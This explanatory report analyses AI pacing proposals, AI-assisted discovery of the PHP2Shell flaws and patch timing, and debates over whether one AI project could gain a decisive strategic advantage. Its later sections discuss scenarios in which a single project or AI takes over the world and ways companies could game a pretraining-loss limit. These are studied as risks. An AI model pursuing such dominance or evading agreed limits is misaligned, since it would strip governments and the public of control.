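| 1.2 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 10 | 13 | 54 | 81 |

This simple version assumes that the wait ends before the next model is ready. If models are improving gradually, the wait delays the company only slightly, but if a new model would speed up research tenfold, it delays the company by nearly the full length of the wait. The rule would therefore have the most effect when it is most needed. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

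The delays add up because every new model has its own wait. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay an AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by an estimated two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence, with a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day one. Both estimates use the same group's model, so their agreement adds little confidence.

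All these estimates are uncertain. Lifland assumed that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could use salami tactics here too, staying below that threshold by making many small improvements.

A government could do a lot in four months (126 days) if it already had the legal power and the staff, but little if it still had to pass a statute. Four months is about 40 times as long as Commerce took in June, but only 7% of the time from the Google complaint to the remedies ruling, and about a tenth of the time the EU took to turn a proposal into a law.

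Critics on the safety side want AI development to slow much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 85 although the driver needs to stop. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

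### Who would agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone loses ground, even if all companies would prefer to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI developers as being in this situation. They do sometimes stop alone after a scare. Altman said a security breach in the summer had forced OpenAI to pause its training. The difference between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone is roughly what one would expect given that dilemma.

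To set a joint limit, developers must agree on what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that they base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not train models below an agreed loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, but noted that they don't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore respect the limit and still make its models much more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat, for example by training a model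 never to use the letter Z, which would make it worse at predicting text but could still leave it extremely capable.

Opponents of regulation suspect the companies' motives. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. If a rule requires expensive tests and resident evaluators, a company with billions in revenue can afford them more easily than a new one can. If such rules had existed in 2022, they might have delayed ChatGPT, and Google would have faced its most serious competitor later.

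The charge fits the waiting period less well than the testing rules. The waiting period applies to models at the frontier, so the leading company would lose the most, and a company further back could keep using its best model. Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the new rules, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that wanted an easy law would be more likely to ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on liability and state laws, though he thinks Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". The power to block releases is more open to abuse, since an agency under pressure from the incumbents could hold up a challenger just as it was about to overtake them.

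## Software flaws: attackers and defenders with AI in 2026

Security teams have far less time to respond than regulators do. Once a flaw in widely used software is known, attackers try to exploit it before defenders can write, test and install a fix. Both sides now use AI, so software security offers early evidence of what happens when both can act at machine speed.

### How fast attackers have become

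Time-to-exploit is the time from the release of a fix, or patch, to the first known attack through the flaw it repairs. Time-to-patch is the time from the discovery of a flaw until a defender has installed the patch. It covers both writing the patch, which the developer does once, and installing it, which every owner of an affected machine has to do.

Owners of vulnerable computers can have only minutes to respond once an attack begins. On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by David Moore and colleagues, the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Growth slowed as the worm clogged the network, but it still reached about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all. It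 carried no destructive code, yet its traffic put cash machines out of service and led to cancelled flights.

Nobody could have organised a response to the Slammer worm in ten minutes. But Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, and the worm spread because so many owners hadn't installed it.

Owners rarely get six months now. Google's analysts measured an average time-to-exploit of 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Their latest estimate, in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), is −7 days, meaning that the average attack came a week before the patch. Mandiant is Google's incident-response firm, and its yearly report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

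| What the figure measures | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to first attack, for flaws that attackers used | 63 days (2018) | −7 days |
| Median time an intruder stays before anyone detects the break-in | 11 days (2024) | 14 days |
| Time for one criminal group to pass its access to another | Hours | 22 seconds |

The average can mislead because a few early attacks lower it a lot. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and two others 3 and 36 days after theirs, the average is also −7. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. Mandiant's other figures come from organisations that had suffered a targeted attack, so they don't describe a typical company either. Still, exploited flaws were the attackers' most common way in, at 32% of cases, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026).

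Defenders are still slow to fix flaws. Claw Times, a news aggregator, quotes the security company Edgescan's finding that organisations take 74 days on average to fix a known serious flaw. It adds that companies with over 1,000 employees never fix 45% of theirs, though "never" presumably means within the period Edgescan observed. These figures include many flaws that no attacker uses, and sensible companies fix the dangerous ones first, so the typical gap between attack and repair is probably shorter than they imply.

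### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that roughly 70% of websites use. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a server.

AI models helped find both flaws. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, the security firm Calif found the first with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during an OpenAI-funded audit. The Google-owned security company Wiz said it found the flaws independently some weeks later, using Google's and OpenAI's models.

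| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the problem behind the first flaw |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report that attackers could exploit the problem |
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers start to circulate online |
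| 21 October, about 02:00 | More attacks hit Amazon's decoys |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the patches |
| 23–24 October | Hackers break into 24 firewalls, according to the security company Dream |

PHP's developers knew about the first problem for two years without fixing it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls this a structural failure. Every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking other people's software, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not choose one. Few people understood that part of the code, and they had other work. Nobody knew of a way to exploit the problem, so it never became urgent.

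Calif found a way 12 days into its audit, and the Foundation made the fix its top priority from then on. AI arguably helped most by showing that the danger was real, which ended the team's indecision. Faster programming alone would not have ended it.

Writing, testing and distributing the patches took another 71 days. Meanwhile the developers used coordinated disclosure, in which the people who know about a flaw keep it secret until an agreed date. They gave the patches to the largest web hosts first. This pre-arranged response depended on secrecy, and on 20 October a user of the Hacker News forum leaked some information about the flaws. The PHP developers brought the release forward by a day. Daniel Scherzer, who had joined the Foundation in September, submitted the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

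Many website owners did not wait for the patches but, like the Chicago exchange in 2010, stopped first and fixed the problem afterwards. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that European and British cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and that French public administrations and the University of Vienna were among those that did. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

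Attacks increased sharply once the patches were public. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. The total reached hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions. This is partly because a patch shows attackers which code was faulty, which puts anyone who hasn't installed it in more danger than before.

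### Why the damage was limited

Very few of these attempts seem to have worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported still no sign of widespread exploitation on the afternoon of 26 October. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoys he had set up to be easy to break into. The security company Palo Alto Networks had blamed the flaws for an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the claim because it could not confirm it.

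More evidence came three days later, when *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Dream described a larger campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese group. The hackers started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network, narrowed it to 240 that matched their tools, and got into 24. Two of these appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and the hackers concentrated on them. The US cyber agency declined to comment on Dream's account.

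In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026), who had expected a wave of mass hacking, gives two main reasons why there wasn't more damage. The flaws mostly stayed secret until the largest hosts had their patches, and they were hard to exploit. The difficulty probably explains more, because early patches protected the big hosts but not the many servers whose owners hadn't updated. If the flaws had been easy to exploit, millions of attempts should have taken over a large share of those servers within days, and there were no reports that they had.

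That difficulty may not last. Dream found that the hackers it investigated had adapted their attack to one type of firewall, and dozens of experts had said that most attacks on PHP would need such tailoring. This takes skilled work, which AI can increasingly do. Dream also found traces of several AI tools, including Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The head of Trail of Bits, a security firm that audits PHP, says the firm has an unpublished attack that works on standard configurations. If criminals had developed a similar attack in the first week, October might have been much worse.

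Some of the damage may also not have been discovered yet. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the hackers installed only a way to get back in later. According to Mandiant's figures, spies can stay in a network for up to four months before anyone notices, so intrusions from late October could still come to light in February 2027.

By December people were asking whether the industry had overreacted, the subject of *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). With hindsight, some of the sites that went offline could probably have stayed up. But their owners had to decide before anyone knew how hard the flaws were to exploit, and a few hours offline did most of them much less harm than a break-in would have.

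The emergency also continued after the headlines stopped. Details of another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the October patches, and PHP was still preparing a patch for it 27 days later, on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That day PHP patched seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). As far as anyone knows, attackers made little use of these flaws, but the developers had clearly not got ahead of the problem.

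### The head start from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to give defenders more time by restricting Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, to selected organisations. These organisations could use the model through its Project Glasswing programme to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar.

The programme found many flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 of them in one release that month. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But when Anthropic announced the model, it said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

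The PHP Foundation scanned PHP with Mythos too, working with Alpha-Omega, a group that funds open-source security. The scan apparently did not reveal how dangerous the memory problem was, because the Foundation credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with that discovery. Calif says that knowing PHP's history mattered more than which model it used, and that no model can find every bug from a simple prompt. After an organisation has checked its code with the best available model, the next model, or a better-informed person using the same one, may still find flaws.

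In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on how large an advantage Anthropic was sharing. Its review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. The PHP case suggests that the ability to exploit flaws can help defenders as well as attackers. PHP's developers had already found their problem, but their work on a fix kept stalling until someone showed that attackers could exploit it.

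The head start was shorter than the trend among other developers implied. A seven-month lead would have lasted until November, but Anthropic itself released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, about nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became widely available in July, and by 11 August Calif had used it to help find a way into most of the world's web servers.

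Calif says it used only generally available models, although Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, says OpenAI's programme offers access to restricted ones. Calif's success shows that by August people outside Project Glasswing could do the kind of work that had worried Anthropic in April, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 matched Mythos at hacking in general.

Nine weeks, or 63 days, is less than the 74 days that organisations take on average to fix a serious flaw. It was enough for Mozilla, which can write its own patches and deliver them automatically to most users. A hospital or a small manufacturer would have needed its suppliers to find the flaws and write the patches, and then its own staff to install them, within the same nine weeks.

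### Can defenders keep a secret for long enough?

Flaws are harder to keep secret when several groups have similar models. Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying PHP problem on the same day, and Wiz reported it 13 days later. If three groups of defenders can find a flaw within two weeks, attackers might find it in the 71 days the developers spent preparing their patches. Nobody knows how the person who attacked Amazon's decoy on 17 October learned about the flaws. Whittaker says skilled attackers may have stolen the details or discovered them independently.

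Attackers also have less reason to save the flaws they find. AI audits reduce what Axelrod and Iliev call persistence, the chance that a secret flaw will still be usable later if it isn't used now.

Developers could respond by keeping flaws secret for a shorter time, but they would have to write and test patches faster. AI can help with this, but at PHP a person still makes every decision and works on every patch. AI has also increased the number of reports the security team must read. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and dealt with over 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that no report gets a verdict until a team member has read it and tried to reproduce the problem.

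### Installation is the slow step

Even if AI removes these delays and developers write a good patch within hours of discovering a flaw, owners still have to install it, and attackers can use AI to turn the published patch into an attack. The table shows how many machines are still exposed when the first working attack appears, if half of those still unpatched receive the patch every 30 days or every 3 days.

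| First working attack after the patch | Exposed if half install every 30 days | Exposed if half install every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 23% | Almost none |
| 7 days | 85% | 20% |
| 1 day | 98% | 79% |
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 99% |

When attackers needed two months, ordinary maintenance protected most machines. If they need one day, even installing patches ten times as fast leaves about four in five machines exposed at first, though it shortens the time they stay exposed. To protect machines on the first day, defenders must install the patch before its release, as the large web hosts did in October, or disconnect the machines until they can patch them.

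Owners often have good reasons to be slow to install patches. A bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many companies therefore test patches before installing them. AI could speed up testing, but somebody still has to accept the risk that a patch will stop a factory or a payment system.

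Some owners don't know what software they run. Website operators spent 21 October working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). PHP can also be hidden inside other products, including the firewalls that Dream described, which appear to have been running outdated software (Fadilpašić, *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*, 2026).

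The speed of AI therefore helps defenders most where one company controls both the software and its updates, as with a browser or a cloud service. Such a company can use AI to find a flaw, write the patch and deliver it to nearly everyone before attackers learn of the flaw. It can also check new code before releasing it, so some flaws never reach the public. Over several years, this could make such software much safer.

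Attackers gain most where thousands of separate owners each have to fix their own systems. Like members of a coalition with no leader, the slowest owners may never respond. PHP issued no official patches for version 8.1 or older, so people running those versions had to move to a newer one, which can mean rewriting parts of a website. If a manufacturer no longer supports a firewall or factory controller, the only complete fix may be to buy a new one and send someone to install it.

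## How long an AI developer's lead lasts

A lead is how far the front-runner is ahead, measured in capability or in the time a rival needs to catch up. In hacking, the lead that Claude Mythos Preview gave Anthropic lasted about four months. People who expect AI to make one developer dominant think that later leads could grow, or that a lead of a few months could become long enough to win.

### Would rivals be close behind?

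Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described the speed of AI progress as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance. Once AI does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds to the effort, so progress could accelerate sharply. A fast takeoff, as he described it, would last minutes, hours or days.

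Rival projects are often months apart. If the first finishes its takeoff within days, the second won't have started its own, and governments will have no time to form a coalition or pass a law. The leading project could then use its AI to keep everyone else from catching up. According to a reader's 2020 summary of the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought the front-runner might gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slower takeoff, because progress would accelerate so steeply once AI was driving it.

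Some readers thought the case for a fast takeoff was weak. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a contributor to an online reading group objected that the main reasons for expecting low recalcitrance (that is, for expecting AI to be easy to improve) were one-off gains, such as spare computing power, that developers had probably already used up. If so, the case for a fast takeoff depends on how much effort goes into improving AI, and so on how much AI contributes to its own research.

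The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply to Bostrom in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and that this AI would already transform the economy and give its owner almost as much military power as the better version would. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast, since doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

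If this is right, the front-runner's closest rivals will have AI almost as good as its own, and together they may well be stronger. Critics reply that slightly worse AI can be far less useful, since chimpanzees have brains much like human ones but have built nothing close to a civilisation. The usual answer is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies do select AI for it, so AI's usefulness should rise more steadily. So far the steadier picture has fitted better, as developers have sold each generation of models while working on the next, and their competitors have stayed within months of them.

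### The case for a short but decisive lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted that takeoff might be slow but did not find this reassuring. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) started from Christiano's remark that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster".

Kokotajlo first looked at how much a technological lead had been worth in the past. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. He thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He gave the Germany of 1939 about a 90% chance against the entire world of 1910. No country ever led all the others by 30 years. But if progress is 10 times as fast, a lead of 3 years is worth what 30 years was then, and if it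 is 100 times as fast, about 3.6 months is enough.

Kokotajlo then asked whether one project could keep such a lead. Suppose each project can use all public discoveries plus those it has kept secret. The project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, so it makes discoveries faster than any other project and moves further ahead, even if the rest of the world combined discovers more. Its secrets could still leak, or it might have to sell them, but he didn't expect leaks or sales to speed up as much as research. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, but its parent company kept funding it. He concluded that even in a slow takeoff, there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to take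 over the world.

The essay's main scenario seems to contain a slip. A project's one-year lead shrinks to six months, which Kokotajlo says would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would pass his 30-year test only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

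A more basic problem is that he compares countries with a company. A country 30 years ahead of the rest had better ships, factories and medicine, while a company far ahead in AI research has better software. It must turn that software into weapons, money or influence before anyone has to give way to it. But Kaj Sotala's blog post *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* argues that if attack is easier than defence, an AI might need only a modest edge in one crucial ability, such as biological warfare, to force others to give way. It would also need enough industry of its own to survive afterwards.

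Kokotajlo also considered whether rivals could combine against a leader. During the Industrial Revolution, other countries could have shut a secretive leader out of trade, but he thought AI projects would find it harder to combine because their research depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. That is true, but a coalition controlled by several governments could still prevent the kind of domination people fear from a single company.

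### Ideas and months

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of his argument. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 100 secret ideas and its rivals find 100 ideas a year, they need a year to catch up. If faster research lets them find 1,000 a year, they need only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the project would then need 1,000 secret ideas.

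He compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The gap between them grows from about 30 metres at 10 metres per second to about 90 metres at 30 metres per second, but the front car is still three seconds ahead.

Real projects also use other people's discoveries, which Kokotajlo compares to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the cars are 30 metres apart at 10 metres per second and only the wind speeds them up from then on, they will still be 30 metres apart when they reach 30 metres per second. The lead will have fallen from three seconds to one. A project that makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself is close to this case, because its lead in ideas grows slightly while its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

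Kokotajlo thought that a company making 30% of the world's relevant progress might be an exception. He guessed that having this share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

We can check this with his simple model. Suppose one project keeps all its discoveries secret, everyone else publishes theirs, and both sides make discoveries in proportion to the ideas they can use. Let s be the project's share of all discoveries at the start. If s is below one half, the project eventually has (1 − s)/(1 − 2s) times as many ideas as everyone else. The last two columns of the table show how long the others would then need to catch up.

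| Project's share of discoveries at the start | Its ideas in the long run (others = 1) | Lead if others' ideas double every 12 months | Lead if they double every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| 30% | 1.75 | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 40% | 3 | 19 months | 5 months |
| 50% or more | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Any head start the project had fades, and only its share of discoveries matters in the long run. If that share is 30%, the project ends up with 75% more ideas than everyone else, and it's unclear whether that would be decisive. Its lead grows without limit only if it discovers at least as much as the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo's essay had tried to show that a project could win without discovering that much.

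Kokotajlo still had some doubt about his correction, because leaks and spying depend partly on people, who may not speed up along with research. If research becomes ten times as fast and secrets leak no sooner, a secret kept for a year protects ten times as much progress as before. He was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads, but he thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely with AI than in earlier periods of rapid progress.

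*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. The remaining disagreement was about companies. Kokotajlo thought a company might use its technology to help it gain control of the US government through lobbying and activism, rather than by fighting it.

### How far apart the models were in late 2026

The best public measurements of AI leads compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93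 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

By this method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November, and the other 29 days have passed since then.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the AI evaluator METR to compare the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a person. In September, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models were about 4.4 months behind (5.5 × log₂(1.74)).

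The gap is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking tests from Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Comparison with closed models | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, combined index, 3 December | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, same index and date | 177 days | Raschka |
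| Open models, length of tasks, September | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Open models, average on Epoch AI's general index | About 4 months | Mozilla |
| Best open-weight model, hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |

The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so these figures give a rough idea of the gap between the two countries. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* uses Mozilla's figure as an estimate of this gap. But a Chinese company may have a better model that it keeps closed, which would make the true gap smaller.

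Leading American developers are closer to one another. On 1 September, the best open model on the index that Mozilla used was three points behind the leader. Four closed models ranked above it, so those four were within about three points of each other. Amodei estimated that the leading developers' leads over one another were rarely more than a few months.

All these comparisons use publicly available models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview nine weeks before it released Fable 5, the model that Ergo caught up with. If Mythos Preview would have scored as well as Fable 5, Ergo was about 240 days behind on 3 December instead of 177. Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, and counting those would shorten the gap again.

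It is also hard to predict whether the gap will close. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in one index, which put the gap at zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take this very seriously, because the average gap across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, the gap was still 93 days by Raschka's figure, which came from a different index.

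Mozilla's figures could lead to a similar forecast. The length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast calls for caution, partly because tests go out of date. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using a single set of tests to compare models from different periods. A test on which every good model gets nearly full marks can't show how far ahead the best one is.

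Most measured gaps are between three and seven months. That is at the low end of the range Kokotajlo once thought could be decisive, but a lead of 0.3 years (about four months) would be enough only if progress were 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. His correction also implies that these gaps should shrink as progress speeds up, unless the leader makes a large share of the progress itself.

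Competition makes it expensive for a company to keep its discoveries to itself. Cloutier and colleagues write that open models can now do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. A company that stopped selling its best models would give up revenue on that scale, and its customers could switch to alternatives only months behind.

### Would automated research widen the gap?

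A company could make more than half of the world's AI progress by automating AI research before anyone else. Suppose it is three months ahead when it does this, and automation makes its research four times as fast. Over the next three months it makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. Its rival then automates too and needs three months to make the same progress. The rival is still three months behind, but the gap in capability is four times as large as before. The leader could use that larger gap to win customers or political influence, or to stop the rival from automating.

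In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate the speed-up. Sytsma (2026) summarises their findings in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They found that better software was improving AI as much as doubling its computing power every six months would. They thought that automating research would plausibly make software progress three to six times as fast, which would cut the doubling time to one or two months.

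A speed-up of this size would not necessarily become an intelligence explosion. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement speeds up research more than the added difficulty of finding the next one slows it down. Otherwise research gets faster once and then slows again.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher says automated research probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. The older idea was that one program would rewrite itself until it was far beyond human intelligence. Now thousands of researchers work with AI systems that began by writing code and running simple experiments. Ord doubts that writing code is what holds research back, because someone also has to choose the experiments, notice which problems matter and invent new designs. Even if AI could do all of this, he thinks progress might level off.

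Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* is more pessimistic. It considers a scenario in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027. A leading American company would very likely get there first, and most of the intelligence explosion that followed would come from better software. Forethought thinks such rapid progress would increase the risk that one company or government gains a decisive strategic advantage.

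The best recent evidence falls between these views. METR's finding that AI nearly doubles the speed of Anthropic's progress suggests a large effect, but a smaller one than the threefold to sixfold speed-up that Eth and Davidson expected from full automation. The finding doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating after that.

Even a takeoff lasting years could be too fast for many responses. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Davidson forecast the length of takeoff, measured from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He gave a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, a 50% chance that it would take less than three years, and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten. The EU took slightly more than three years to get its AI Act from proposal to law.

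### RAND's model of economic dominance

A leader might also become dominant by getting richer, without a sudden takeoff. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage, meaning that a lead in AI keeps widening the gap in income until the follower can't realistically close it. His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology (X), deployment (Z), hardware (H) and income (Y). Deployment means how widely the economy uses AI. All the gaps are on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps represent equal multiples. After the leader's initial advantages have faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

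Change in X = aX + βZ

Change in Z = ρX + bZ − τ(Z − H), where the last term applies only if Z is greater than H

Change in H = μY + cH

The terms with a, b and c describe how each gap would change by itself. A negative value means the gap shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. The other terms connect the gaps. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, ρ is how strongly better technology increases its use, and μ is how much extra income goes into hardware. τ slows deployment when there is too little hardware. When hardware is the limit, the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so H replaces Z in the first line.

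A lead can become self-reinforcing in three ways:

- If a is positive, a larger technology gap makes itself grow faster. This is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.
- If hardware is plentiful, wider use can improve the technology, which then leads to still wider use. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.
- If hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, run more AI, learn more from it and earn even more.

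The flywheel works without an intelligence explosion if β × ρ is greater than a × b. For example, suppose a and b are both −0.2, so that the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink on their own, and β and ρ are both 0.3. Then β × ρ is 0.09 and a × b is 0.04, so the lead still grows.

Hardware shortages slow the leader at first, because it can't run as much AI as it would like. But later they can protect its lead, because it can afford to build more capacity than the follower.

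Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the system tended back towards equality. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for all 20 years to get that far ahead. In the remaining runs, the gap also tended to widen, but so slowly that the leader was on average only 30% richer at the end.

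The length of the initial advantage had a large effect on how large the lead became, but little effect on whether it became self-reinforcing. When investment responded quickly to higher productivity, lengthening the advantage from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%. When investment responded slowly, the share rose from 39% to 58%. The share of runs that tended back towards equality stayed close to a fifth.

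Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. Those runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the other 82 usually took longer.

### When the follower tries to stop it

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower intervenes once the leader's income is five times its own. He used only the runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap and compared two policies. Denial restricts the leader's chips and supply chains, which slows its technological progress and makes it harder to turn income into hardware. Containment limits where the leader can sell and use its AI, for example through technical standards and purchasing rules in allied countries.

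| Policy and strength | Hundredfold gap prevented, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap prevented, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial usually works when the lead comes from accumulating hardware and experience, but it rarely works against an intelligence explosion. When it didn't prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years without an intelligence explosion and 1.3 years with one.

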